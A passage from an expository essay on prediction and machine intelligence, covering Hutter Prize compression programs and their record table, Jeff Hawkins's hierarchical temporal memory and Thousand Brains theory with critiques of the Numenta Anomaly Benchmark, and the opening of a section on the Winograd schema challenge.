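Suppose the text so far ends in "the United Sta". The next letter is "t", and the program has already coded its first three bits, which are the same for all lower-case letters. The fourth bit is 0 for the letters from "a" to "o" and 1 for those from "p" to "z". The predictor that sees only "ta" leans slightly towards 0, because "tain", "tal" and "tan" are common. The one that sees "Sta" thinks of "State" and "Start" as well as "Stand", and gives a 1 a probability of 0.8. The third has found "United States" earlier in the file and gives 0.95. (These probabilities are invented, as are the weights below.)

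The program first converts each probability into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero for an even chance and grow without limit as a predictor becomes more certain. It multiplies each value by that predictor's weight, adds the results, and converts the sum back into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i w_i s_i}}, \qquad s_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

With all three weights at 0.3, the sum is 1.18 and the probability of a 1 is 0.765. The bit is a 1, so encoding it takes 0.39 bits. A plain average of the three probabilities would have given 0.717 and taken 0.48 bits. Combining log-odds works better here because probabilities near 0 or 1 affect the result more than probabilities near 0.5.

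The program then adjusts the weights. If y is the bit that occurred and η is a small learning rate, each weight changes by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y - p)\,s_i$$

| Predictor's context | Probability of a 1 | Log-odds | Weight before | Weight if the bit is 1 | Weight if the bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last two letters, "ta" | 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.300 | 0.290 | 0.331 |
| Word so far, "Sta" | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.194 |
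| Earlier match for "United Sta" | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.300 | 0.369 | 0.075 |

The table uses a learning rate of 0.1, much higher than a real compressor would use, to make the changes visible. If the predictors made the same three predictions again after the 1, the program would give a 1 a probability of 0.807 and encode it in 0.31 bits, down from 0.39. If the first bit had been a 0, encoding it would have taken 2.09 bits and the weights would have moved more than three times as far, mostly by reducing the weight of the predictor that had been most confident.

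PAQ adjusts its weights after every bit, using the standard method of training a neural network, applied to a network with a single layer. The decompressor does not need to receive the weights, because it makes the same adjustment after decoding each bit. PAQ also keeps several sets of weights and chooses between them by context, so it can give long matches more weight in a table than in prose.

### What the later winners added

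Knoll's cmix combines PAQ's predictors with others, including an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries a memory from one character to the next. The LSTM trains on the file as the program compresses it. Cmix was the best text compressor under no time limit until 2020, but version 21 needs about 31 GB of memory and more than seven days for enwik9, far outside the prize's limits. Much of the later winners' work was to bring it within those limits. Saurabh Kumar's fast-cmix, which won in 2023, improved mainly in speed, which leaves time for better predictors.

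Orav and Knoll (2024), in *fx2-cmix*, describe the current record holder, which runs 461 models on each bit. They removed sixteen predictors and mixers from the previous version so that the rest could be more elaborate within the time limit. On their test machine, the program took 65 of the 68 hours allowed.

Before compressing, the program replaces common words with short codes from a dictionary of 44,515 entries and simplifies the Wikipedia formatting. Its predictors use both the codes and the decoded words. A routine called a stemmer reduces related forms such as "compress" and "compressed" to a common stem and labels some words by type, such as article, conjunction or preposition. The program keeps four running lists of recent words, two of which omit certain types, including articles and conjunctions. After "the temple and the", the two nearest words give little information about the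 next noun, but in these two lists the most recent word is "temple". Orav and Knoll report that recognising these word types improved compression a great deal.

Orav and Knoll also changed the order of the articles. Margaritov had won in 2021 with a program that sorted Wikipedia by similarity, so that the predictors could use what they had learned from an article on one Roman emperor when they processed another soon after. Orav and Knoll produced a better order with a commercial neural network that turns each article into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. They reduced each list to a single number, sorted and grouped the articles by it, and moved images and disambiguation pages to the end by hand.

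The submission does not include the neural network that read the articles. The program needs to store only the resulting order, which takes a few bytes per article but draws on the knowledge of a much larger language model. The rules allow this, but it complicates any claim that fx2-cmix learned on its own which subjects belong together. Programmers also wrote the lists of word types by hand, so part of the 2024 record came from people's knowledge of grammar, whereas the organisers had predicted that major progress would come from compressors that learn such rules from the data.

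### The records

The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists eight awards, four for each file. Rhatushnyak won all four enwik8 awards. The table also gives each record's average in bits per character, counting one byte as one character.

| Date | Winner | Program | Total bytes | Bits per character | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **enwik8** | | | | | |
| Mar 2006 | Mahoney (baseline) | paq8f | 18,324,887 | 1.47 | none |
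| Sep 2006 | Rhatushnyak | paq8hp5 | 17,073,018 | 1.37 | €3,416 |
| May 2007 | Rhatushnyak | paq8hp12 | 16,481,655 | 1.32 | €1,732 |
| May 2009 | Rhatushnyak | decomp8 | 15,949,688 | 1.28 | €1,614 |
| Nov 2017 | Rhatushnyak | phda9 | 15,284,944 | 1.22 | €2,085 |
| **enwik9** | | | | | |
| Jul 2019 | Rhatushnyak (baseline) | phda9 1.8 | 116,673,681 | 0.933 | none |
| May 2021 | Margaritov | starlit | 115,352,938 | 0.923 | €9,000 |
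| Jul 2023 | Kumar | fast-cmix | 114,156,155 | 0.913 | €5,187 |
| Feb 2024 | Orav | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 0.901 | €6,911 |
| Sep 2024 | Orav and Knoll | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 0.886 | €7,950 |

The awards total €37,895. As of June 2026 the prize's page listed none after 2024, although programmers were still submitting entries. *cmix-obias*, a 2026 submission, is based on another programmer's version of fx2-cmix. Its code runs 76% faster, which leaves time for a larger LSTM. It also includes a small network trained in advance, whose weights take up 23,002 bytes.

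Hutter had expected improvements of at most about 1% a year, and he was right. The enwik9 record fell by 5% between July 2019 and September 2024, and the enwik8 record had fallen at a similar pace. Bits per character fell sharply in 2020 only because the contest switched from enwik8 to enwik9. Rhatushnyak's phda9 1.8 needs 1.20 bits per character for enwik8 and 0.93 for enwik9, because it starts with no knowledge of English and enwik9 gives it ten times as much text to learn from.

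Until 2017 the rules did not require winners to publish their source code, and Rhatushnyak did not publish his. The organisers came to regret this, because nobody else could use the ideas in the winning programs and other contestants found it hard to catch up. The rules now require open source code. Since then each winning program has built on the one before, and four people have won awards.

### The benchmark without limits

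Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on the same enwik9 file, with no prize money and no limits on time, memory or hardware. Its March 2026 table has 215 entries. Fabrice Bellard's nncp, which predicts with a transformer, ranked first at 107,261,318 bytes, followed by cmix and fx2-cmix.

Bellard, a French programmer, avoided storing a large neural network with the compressed text by training it during compression. The network starts with no knowledge of the text. It predicts the next stretch, the arithmetic coder uses the predictions to encode that stretch, and the network then trains on it. As in PAQ, the decompressor repeats the same training, so it doesn't need a copy of the trained network. The 2021 version had 56 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At the usual four bytes each, they would take up 224 MB, twice the size of the whole compressed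 file.

The same program can have different totals on the Hutter Prize page and Mahoney's page. Mahoney adds the compressed file to one copy of the decompressor in a zip archive, while the prize also counts the compressor. Fx2-cmix's self-extracting archive is 110,351,665 bytes, which is its total on Mahoney's page. The prize adds its 441,463-byte compressor, for a total of 110,793,128. When the decompressor is separate from the archive, the prize counts the compressor once and the decompressor twice. Phda9 1.8 uses one 42,944-byte program for both jobs, so the prize adds that size to its archive three times and Mahoney adds it once.

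Nncp has since lost its lead. In September 2026 Tommy He entered a transformer with 163 million parameters that also learns as it compresses (*tufazip*, 2026). It ranked second at the time, and an improved version reached 105,388,353 bytes. According to Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, twelve programs ranked above the improved version by 19 November, all of which mix a transformer's predictions with those of hand-built models. The smallest total the article gives is 89.35 MB, for cmix-neif 2.0.

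| Program | Predictor | Total (MB) | Bits per character | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cmix-neif 2.0 | Transformer and hand-built models | 89.35 | 0.715 | 49 hours on four processor cores |
| tufazip, second version | Transformer | 105.39 | 0.843 | 7.3 days on two GPUs |
| nncp 3.2 | Transformer | 107.26 | 0.858 | 67 hours on one GPU |
| cmix 21 | Hand-built models and LSTM | 108.24 | 0.866 | 173 hours |
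| fx2-cmix | Hand-built models and LSTM | 110.35 | 0.883 | 76 hours on one core |
| gzip | Repeated strings | 322.63 | 2.581 | under 2 minutes |

Tom's Hardware reports the 89.35 MB figure as a benchmark result, not a prize award. Under the prize's formula, a valid entry of that size would earn about €97,000, more than twice what Hutter has paid so far.

Before these hybrids, a transformer running on a GPU beat the prize-winning fx2-cmix, which runs on a single ordinary processor core, by less than 3%. Both kinds of program started untrained and had only a gigabyte to learn from. Neural networks decisively overtook other language models when companies trained them on vastly more text, which neither contest allows. The hybrids also show that the two kinds of model capture different regularities, since a transformer mixed with hand-built predictors compresses much better than the transformers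 in the table do alone.

### Compressing better than a person

The prize is based on the idea that better compression shows greater understanding. Its organisers also claim that enwik9 contains about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult has, and that a program that compressed it better than a human could would outperform humans in human environments. They think most people would agree that such a program was AGI.

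Using compression as a threshold for AGI requires an estimate of how well a person would do, and the organisers take theirs from Shannon's guessing experiment. His limits of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character correspond to 75 MB and 162.5 MB for a billion characters. Mahoney's table of March 2026 lists 31 programs below the higher figure. One of them, nanozipltcb, compresses enwik9 to 161.7 MB in about a minute by sorting the file so that characters with similar neighbours come together. Nobody supposes that it understands anything, so the higher estimate is useless as a threshold.

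The organisers use the lower estimate, 75 MB, as their target, and no program has reached it. At Hutter's rate of 1% a year, the record would take nearly forty years to get there. But the target is weakly supported, because Shannon's figure is for plain letters and spaces. It has to be raised to allow for capitals and punctuation, and lowered to allow for the quarter of enwik9 that is not clean text, much of which is easy to predict.

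These corrections are large enough to change the result. Suppose a person needs 0.85 bits per character for the prose, which is Shannon's lower figure plus Mahoney's quarter of a bit for capitals and punctuation, and 0.3 bits per character for everything else, which is a guess because nobody has measured it. The human score is then about 89 MB, almost exactly the size that cmix-neif achieved in 2026. A slightly higher guess would put the program ahead of the person, and a slightly lower one would put it behind. No one has yet tested a person on a sample of enwik9.

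Even with a careful measurement, a program can beat a person on this file by memory alone. Enwik9 contains thousands of articles about American towns that a contributor's program generated from census tables, with the same sentences and different numbers. A reader will remember the general pattern, but a compressor can save more bits by storing the exact wording and punctuation. The comparison with people is meant to show that a program predicts as well as someone who understands the text, but a program with exact recall can match that person while understanding much less.

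Fraser (2026), a computational linguist in Munich, raised similar doubts about the winners in a talk, *The Hutter Prize*. These programs often exploit the file's XML structure and the conventions of the English Wikipedia, and recent ones are probably heavily fitted to enwik9, although PAQ8 does not seem to be. Nobody knows whether the winners' gains come from syntax, meaning or formatting. Fraser ended by asking whether a program with a better score is more intelligent.

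He also observed that a deep model of meaning adds more to the size of the program than it saves in compressed text. For example, a 500,000-byte module of facts about geography would add a million bytes, or 8 million bits, to the score, because both the compressor and the archive need it. If each use saves 3 bits, the module has to help about 2.7 million times, or once every 375 characters, to make up for its size. Better handling of punctuation could help that often, but knowledge of one subject would be unlikely to, even if it reflected real understanding.

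### Why the model's size counts

Hutter has several reasons for counting the size of the program. The simplest is that otherwise anyone could win with a gigabyte-long decompressor that contains all of enwik9 and prints it from an empty archive. Subtler versions of this trick are hard to detect. For example, a network trained on the internet has probably been trained on the test text or copies of it, and will predict it well from memory. Machine learning researchers usually guard against this by testing on text they have kept out of the training set. Hutter thinks that method always leaves some doubt about leaks, whereas counting every byte of the program makes cheating pointless, because the answers must be in either the archive or the program and both count toward the total size.

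The price of one byte per byte also has a theoretical basis. Minimum description length, a principle of statistics, recommends the model M that minimises

$$L(M) + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(X \mid M)}$$

where L(M) is the length of the model in bits and the second term is its total log loss on the data X. If the rules charged only half the model's length, the best entry would be one that stored the compressed file inside the program and so paid half price for it. Counting the compressor as well stops a contestant from using a supercomputer to create the archive and then submitting a trivial program that copies it out. It also makes large hand-written word tables two or three times as expensive.

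The prize limits hardware because Hutter wants to reward ideas, and anyone with more computing power can compress better with the same idea. He excluded GPUs because they favour algorithms that do the same operation on many numbers at once. A penalty for slowness would not have been enough. The natural penalty in theory is one bit for each doubling of the running time, so a program that runs for 30 days would be penalised only 21 bits more than one that finishes in a second.

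The effect on large language models is drastic. A model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 GB at two bytes each, 26 times the size of the uncompressed file. In fact no model larger than about 110 MB could win even if it predicted every character of enwik9 perfectly. The essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, which the writer Gwern Branwen published on his site in 2026, calculates how much text would make a large model worthwhile. If a model is 1 TB larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text, it pays for itself only after

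$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}}{0.01 \text{ bits per byte}} = 8 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

which is 800 TB. The contest provides one eight-hundred-thousandth of that. Judged by the quality of prediction alone, the advantage of a pretrained model is large: Tacconelli (2026), in *Nacrith*, needed 0.94 bits per byte for enwik8 with one, while the last prize-winning program needed 1.22.

Hutter's answer is that large networks can enter if they learn during compression, as nncp does, because then only their short untrained code counts toward their size. The time limit rules out most such entries, and the text is still only a gigabyte. Tommy He tried a compromise on Mahoney's benchmark. He trained a small starter network of 34 million parameters in advance and compressed it to 4.33 MB, about one bit per parameter. The full network begins from copies of it. The second version of tufazip,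 which used the starter, produced a result 0.6 MB smaller than the first, which had learned everything from the file. The prior training therefore helped slightly, but only after the starter network had been heavily compressed.

The Hutter Prize counts the size of the decompressor along with the compressed file, which is a sound way to define the shortest description of one particular file. The rule measures how much a program can learn from a gigabyte of text, a real ability in which people still seem to be far better than machines. It is a poor way to compare the capabilities of two existing systems, because it counts a model's full size against its compression of a single encyclopedia extract, even though the model uses the same knowledge for everything else it does.

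Gwern proposes to prevent memorisation by testing systems on Wikipedia edits that have not yet been made, instead of limiting the systems' size. Contestants would submit frozen systems of any size, and the organisers would score them, within a fixed computing budget, on how well they predict the changes that editors make over the following month or year. This would also test more than compressing a fixed text does, since predicting which articles will need revision requires some idea of how the world will change. Each entrant would see the reigning champion's predictions and be paid only for improving on them, so a larger model that merely repeated them would earn nothing.

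### Influence on mainstream AI

Gwern concludes that the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in twenty years. He compares the winners to the demo scene, in which programmers compete to fit impressive graphics into tiny files. He thinks the prize's most lasting contribution may be the files enwik8 and enwik9, which researchers use as convenient tests for language models. These researchers generally report the loss on held-out text and leave out the size of the model, which the contest counts.

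Bowery (2024) takes a more favourable view, pointing out in *Kaido Orav’s fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!* that the winners had "predicted the next token" since 2006, many years before this was fashionable. That is true, but IBM's speech group had done the same in the 1970s, and Bengio and colleagues had trained a neural network to predict the next word in 2003. The organisers can fairly claim that they kept saying, through years when few researchers were interested, that this kind of prediction leads to general intelligence, but they did not show how to achieve it.

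In most of the documented cases, contestants borrowed from mainstream research. They took the transformer from it, and the neural network that sorted Orav and Knoll's articles came from a company that sells language technology. Large language models do not use the contest's own speciality, mixing hundreds of hand-built predictors on one processor core. In principle, the prize supported the idea that prediction is a route to general intelligence, since it paid people to improve prediction for that purpose. But its limits kept contestants from using the huge increases in text and computing that turned next-word prediction into general-purpose systems.

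## Jeff Hawkins's memory-prediction theory and hierarchical temporal memory

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who helped create the PalmPilot handheld computer in the 1990s, studied the brain and concluded that prediction is the core of intelligence. In *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee, he claimed that the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, runs the same learning algorithm everywhere, storing sequences of patterns and using them to predict what the senses will deliver next. In 2005 he co-founded a company, Numenta, to build machines that work the same way.

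### The memory-prediction framework

The idea of a single algorithm came from the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle, who argued in 1978 that the regions of the neocortex look so alike that they probably all perform the same computation. In his view, sight and hearing differ only because the regions that handle them receive different signals. Later experiments supported this. When researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex, it developed some of the organisation of visual cortex. In blind people, reading Braille activates the visual cortex.

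Hawkins illustrated the role of prediction with a front door. If someone moved the knob an inch while you were out, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, even if you hadn't been thinking about it. He inferred that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to feel, see and hear, and that people become aware of these predictions mainly when one fails. Montana State University's *A New Framework of Intelligence*, course notes on the book, adds that many areas of the neocortex can predict at once and that the predictions need not be exact. Hawkins defined understanding as the use of memory to make predictions.

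Mahoney started from the Turing test, which judges a machine by its answers, whereas Hawkins thought AI had failed because it concentrated on behaviour. He pointed out that a person lying still in the dark can be thinking intelligently. His predictor also learns from streams of sensation instead of stored text, and its design has to agree with what biologists know about the cortex. His theory did not specify a quantity for the machine to minimise, so it had no equivalent of log loss, which shows whether a change has improved a compressor.

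Reviewers liked the book's ambition more than its details. A reviewer on Fourmilab, the software entrepreneur John Walker's website, called the seventy-page chapter on how the cortex might carry out the algorithm "sketchy". In a favourable notice in *Book Reviews*, on the programmer Adam Tornhill's site, the reviewer agreed with Hawkins that intelligent machines have to be based on how the human brain works.

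### How hierarchical temporal memory works

Numenta called its version of the theory hierarchical temporal memory, or HTM. Dileep George, a co-founder, developed its first form before he left in 2010 to start another AI company, Vicarious. *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model* (Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins, 2015) describes a later form that follows the anatomy of neurons more closely. This form covers a single region of cortex, so it leaves out the hierarchy.

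The network has 2,048 columns of 32 cells each. Every input, such as a letter, activates 40 of the columns, about 2%. A pattern of this kind, in which few units are active and each carries part of the meaning, is a sparse distributed representation. Two unrelated patterns share on average only

$$\frac{40 \times 40}{2048} \approx 0.8$$

columns. HTM treats a stored pattern as present when more than 15 of its connections are active at once. The chance that two random patterns of 40 columns share that many is about 7 in 10¹⁹, so false matches are extremely rare. The match also survives a good deal of noise, because a pattern with a quarter of its columns wrong still has 30 right.

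All 32 cells in a column receive the same input, so the active columns identify the current letter, and which cells are active within them indicates what came before it. With one active cell in each of 40 columns, there are 32⁴⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, ways to represent the same letter in different contexts.

Each cell also has connections to other cells in the network, grouped into segments that imitate the branches of a real neuron. When more than 15 connections on one segment are active, the cell becomes predicted. It does not fire yet, but if its column then receives input, it fires slightly sooner than its neighbours and suppresses them. If the column receives input and none of its cells was predicted, all 32 fire.

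Cui and colleagues explain the method with two sequences, A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y. After "BC", a trigram model cannot tell whether D or Y is next. When A first appears, HTM has not predicted it, so all 1,280 cells in A's columns fire. The same happens with B. The network then selects one cell in each of B's columns and connects it to cells that were active for A. A new connection starts at a strength of 0.21 and has no effect until it passes 0.5. Each successful repetition adds 0.1, so the connection takes effect after three. The network links C to B and D to C in the same way. For X-B-C-Y, it uses different cells in the columns for B and C.

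| Letters received | Cells active for the last letter | Predicted next |
|---|---|---|
| A | all 1,280 | B, in the version that follows A |
| A, B | the 40 for B after A | C, in the version that follows A and B |
| A, B, C | the 40 for C after A and B | D |
| X, B, C | the 40 for C after X and B | Y |
| B, C (start missing) | 80, both versions of C | D and Y |

The network can predict several letters at once because their patterns barely overlap. Each pattern uses 40 of the 2,048 columns, so ten random patterns together occupy about 370. The chance that an unrelated eleventh pattern falls entirely within those 370 is less than 1 in 10²⁹.

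Learning in HTM is local. A cell that correctly predicted the input strengthens its connections to the cells that were active just before and weakens its connections to the inactive ones. A cell that predicted wrongly weakens its connections very slightly. Cui and colleagues did not derive this rule from a cost function, and they allow that other formulas might work as well or better. In PAQ, by contrast, every weight change is derived from the code length of the last bit. HTM does not produce probabilities, so when Cui and colleagues needed them, they added a small separate network trained to maximise likelihood.

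### HTM against other predictors

Cui and colleagues compared HTM with several methods, including LSTM, the neural network with a memory that later Hutter Prize winners used. In one test, the programs received a continuous stream of short sequences, each followed by a random symbol from a set of 50,000. They had to predict the last element of every sequence, which required remembering how it had begun. HTM reached perfect accuracy after seeing each element once. An LSTM retrained every 1,000 elements on the last 9,000 also reached it, but more slowly and with many passes over the data. After 10,000 elements, Cui and colleagues swapped the endings of pairs of sequences. HTM recovered quickly, while the LSTM was still being retrained partly on old sequences that contradicted the new ones.

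The other main test used real data on the number of taxi passengers in New York in each half hour. The programs had to predict demand two and a half hours ahead. HTM and LSTM had similar errors, and both did much better than two other neural networks and ARIMA, a standard statistical method. Cui and colleagues then cut weekday morning traffic in the data by 20% and raised late evening traffic by 20%. HTM's error returned to normal in about two weeks, while LSTM's stayed high for much longer.

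In HTM's favour, it used the same settings throughout, whereas Cui and colleagues tuned its rivals by hand for the taxi data. But their LSTM had only 20 memory cells, against 65,536 cells in HTM, and a larger one might have done better. On an artificial grammar, HTM scored 98.4% and LSTM 100%, because HTM tended to memorise example sentences. When random symbols replaced elements inside the sequences, HTM lost track of the context and its accuracy fell to about half. Cui and colleagues had tested HTM only on simple streams of symbols or single numbers, and they said it was still unknown whether it could handle speech or video.

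### Missing benchmarks

By this time machine learning researchers were comparing their systems on shared tests of image and speech recognition, where HTM had no notable results. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said in a 2014 question-and-answer session on Reddit that Hawkins had the right intuition, and that he also expected future systems to learn by prediction. But he thought Hawkins had greatly underestimated how hard these ideas were to put into practice. As far as LeCun could tell, HTM had not come close to the best results on any serious task, and he asked whether it minimised any objective function.

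People who liked the theory also complained about the lack of standard test problems. In *Attempting the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark* (2016), the developer fxai, who wrote an independent version of HTM, called this the most frustrating part of the work.

Numenta replied that the usual benchmarks measure the wrong thing. In those benchmarks, a system is trained on one fixed set of data and tested on another with similar statistics, while a brain learns all the time from a stream that keeps changing. Lavin and Ahmad (2015) therefore introduced Numenta's own test, the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*. It contains about 365,000 measurements in 58 series, from sources such as computer servers, industrial machines and social media. A program reads each series in order and raises an alarm when something unusual happens.

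HTM detects anomalies by comparing its prediction with the next value, and it raises an alarm when its recent errors are unusually large for that series. A detection early in a marked window around the anomaly earns almost a full point, and a false alarm typically subtracts about a ninth of a point. Lavin and Ahmad rescaled the totals so that a perfect detector gets 100 and one that never raises an alarm gets 0. HTM scored 64.7, against 47.1 for a program from Twitter and 35.7 for one from the online shop Etsy. In one file of temperature readings from a large machine, only HTM detected a subtle change that preceded a breakdown.

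Lavin and Ahmad chose each program's alarm threshold to maximize its score on the full set of files, with no separate test data, so even a program that produced random numbers scored 16.8. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics* (2016), also from Numenta, extended the comparison to more algorithms.

The independent results were less encouraging for the theory. A model from fxai that remembered only the immediately preceding input scored 64.6, almost the same as the 65.3 then listed for Numenta's program. Giving each column 32 cells, the feature that lets HTM distinguish D from Y in the example above, lowered the score of fxai's baseline model by 2.6 points under fxai's own version of the scoring. Numenta's program scored 52.5 without the step that compares errors with their recent average. fxai concluded that nobody had shown HTM's memory for longer contexts to be useful on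 any real problem. On a later leaderboard in Domino's *Numenta Anomaly Benchmark*, HTM led CAD OSE 70.1 to 69.9, but trailed it 63.1 to 67.0 under the scoring that penalizes false alarms more heavily.

*Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) criticized Numenta's benchmark and three others. Wu and Keogh, of the University of California, Riverside, found that a single line of simple code could pick out the anomalies in most of Numenta's examples. They also disputed the labels. In the New York taxi series, Numenta had marked five anomalies, which it attributed to the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh traced the marathon anomaly to a clock change on the same day. They identified at least seven other events that deserved a label as much, including Independence Day and the protests over the death of Eric Garner,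 so a program would lose points for correctly detecting those events. Wu and Keogh recommended that researchers stop using the benchmark.

Members of Numenta's online forum discussed the criticism in a thread also titled *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*. One objected that a fair test would apply the same line of code to all 58 series, because the hard part is finding one method that works for everything. This reasonably answers the charge that the benchmark is too easy, but it does not address the wrong labels. Another member first told the others not to worry, then looked at the taxi data and decided that he had been too harsh on the paper.

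Even a valid anomaly-detection benchmark would have been weak evidence for Hawkins's larger claim, because a system without general intelligence can spot an odd temperature reading using a little prediction.

### The Thousand Brains theory

Numenta's research moved from sequences to objects. Hawkins and his colleagues set out the Thousand Brains theory in 2019, and he presented it to general readers in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). The theory's unit is the cortical column, a piece of neocortex that contains many thousands of neurons and is much larger than a column in HTM. Each column learns models of whole objects by combining what it senses with where on the object it is sensing, which it tracks in a map called a reference frame. When a finger moves across a mug, a column that receives input from the fingertip can use the movement to work out the new position and predict whether it will feel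 the handle or the rim. Many columns work on the same object at once and agree on what it is by voting. According to the theory, the brain also uses reference frames for abstract subjects such as mathematics.

Prediction remains part of the theory, but movement now plays an equal role. This makes Hawkins's approach even less like text compression, where programs never choose what to read next.

The company and the research later separated. Numenta used what it had learned about sparse networks to make ordinary language models run faster, and the Thousand Brains Project continued the original programme. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes the project's open-source system, Monty, named after Mountcastle. Monty consists of learning modules that correspond to cortical columns, sensor modules that supply them with data, and a motor system that moves the sensors. All the modules exchange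 messages in one standard format, so engineers can add more.

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, including Hawkins, published the first measurements of Monty's abilities in *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025). Monty had to identify household objects from a standard collection, and their orientations, by moving a small sensor over them. They report that it recognised objects in orientations it had not seen, relied on overall shape where ordinary image networks tend to rely on texture, and learned new objects quickly without forgetting old ones. Adding modules that vote made recognition faster. They call Monty nascent. These are still tests of one perceptual skill, twenty years after Hawkins founded a company to build intelligent machines.

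Outside researchers have taken up parts of the theory. *NeuroHex* (2026) uses reference frames to build a coordinate system in which a program can keep updating its model of the world. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) argues that Monty stores each observation as a fixed list of numbers and so loses the order of the sensations, which is essential to the theory. It proposes a fix of about 450 lines of code. According to РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, a Ukrainian news article of June 2026 that cites *Wired*, Jeff Bezos has funded Flourish, a start-up valued at $2.5 billion that also studies cortical columns. Flourish expects a full equivalent of the brain to take seven to ten years.

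### Language models and AI risk

Hawkins does not think predicting text is the way to build general intelligence. In a 2025 paper, he, Leadholm and others argue that people first learn the structure of objects by moving their eyes and hands, and only later attach language to what they know. Companies do the reverse, training a network on far more text than any child hears and then trying to adapt it to the physical world. Hawkins and his co-authors also criticise such networks for overwriting old knowledge when they learn from a changing stream of data.

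Hawkins correctly identified continual learning as a difference between brains and deep learning systems, and robots are still much clumsier than people. But large language models became far more general than anything built on his theory, using the passive training he objected to. This is strong evidence that a system can acquire broad abilities without a body, though one that learns through movement might need much less data.

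Hawkins has been less worried about AI risk than many researchers. In *A Thousand Brains* he argued that the neocortex supplies a model of the world, while drives such as hunger and the wish to survive come from older parts of the brain, so a machine that copied only the neocortex would have no ambitions of its own. He also doubted that a machine could quickly make itself vastly more intelligent, because gathering new knowledge from the world takes time.

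In a 2021 review of the book, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher interested in neuroscience, accepted much of its division between model and drives but drew a different conclusion. He thought that a useful machine has to do things, so its designers will need to give it goals, and that nobody yet knew how to do that safely. Hutter's AIXI has the same two parts, a predictor and a reward.

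## The Winograd schema challenge and the sceptics of text statistics

Many researchers in the 2010s doubted that a program could learn to understand language from the statistics of text. These doubts were hard to test until 2011, when Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a set of questions that he thought a program could not answer from word statistics. By 2020, programs trained to predict text answered nearly as many of them correctly as people did, and the test's designers had to decide what this result meant.

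### One word that changes the answer

The questions take their name from Terry Winograd, who used the original example in his 1972 doctoral thesis on language. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In 2012 Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, gave this pair:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
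- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" refers to the trophy, and in the second to the suitcase. A program receives one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and picks the object that "it" refers to. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as "choose the nearer noun", gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right only half the time. To do better, the program has to connect "big" or "small" with the failure to fit.

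The changed word must not give the answer away by itself. Levesque and his co-authors ruled out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternative, because pills cannot be pregnant. In a schema about a racecar overtaking a school bus, they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. They called the remaining schemas "Google-proof". In another schema, Joan thanks Susan for the help she had "given" or "received". The two words occur in similar contexts, so the researchers expected that a large collection of text would not help a program much.

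Levesque and colleagues thought that a program would need commonsense knowledge about space, time, emotions and much else to pass. They thought the likeliest way to supply it was to write the knowledge down in a formal language and give the program procedures for reasoning with it. They allowed that statistical methods might work better, and wrote "so be it". But they also claimed that anything that passed would very probably be doing what we would call thinking in a person. A program that learned only from text and scored close to 100% would therefore show that they were wrong about either the method or the test.

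### Cheap tricks, pattern recognition and a possible wall

In a 2013 lecture accepting a research award, Levesque attacked programs that use tricks to imitate intelligent behaviour. A press account of the lecture, quoted in Slashdot's *Why Computers Still Don't Understand People*, gives the example of asking whether an alligator can run hurdles. Any adult can work out that it can't, but a Google search returned pages about the Florida Gators, a university athletics team. A program might answer correctly by saying no whenever its text never mentions the animal doing such a thing, but the same trick would lead it to say that a gazelle can't jump a hurdle.

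In *On Our Best Behaviour*, Levesque (2014) concluded that AI should study what intelligent behaviour depends on rather than settle for a good semblance of it. His own multiple-choice test could not fully serve this goal, because a score does not show how a program reached its answers.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) made a related criticism from cognitive science. Lake and his colleagues contrasted pattern recognition, which "treats prediction as primary", with building models of the world that a person can use to explain events, imagine alternatives and plan. Infants know that objects persist and that people have goals. A child who watches an expert play a new video game can therefore guess what the player is trying to reach and avoid, and learns the game faster. Lake and his colleagues predicted that machines that learn as people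 do would need these abilities, as well as causal models and a way of combining known parts into new ideas.

Lake and colleagues limited their prediction to machines meant to resemble human minds, and said that their argument had little bearing on AI that makes no such attempt. They also expected that future neural networks might have intuitive physics and psychology built in, or learn them. They therefore did not rule out that a network trained on prediction would acquire a model of the world because it improved its predictions.

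The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) was more pessimistic. In *Deep Learning*, published that January, he listed ten concerns about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and suggested that it "may well be approaching a wall". He argued that it could not reach AGI unless other techniques supplemented it. One concern was how much data it needed. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can immediately say whether they have one, whereas deep learning worked best with thousands or millions of examples and could not learn from a definition.

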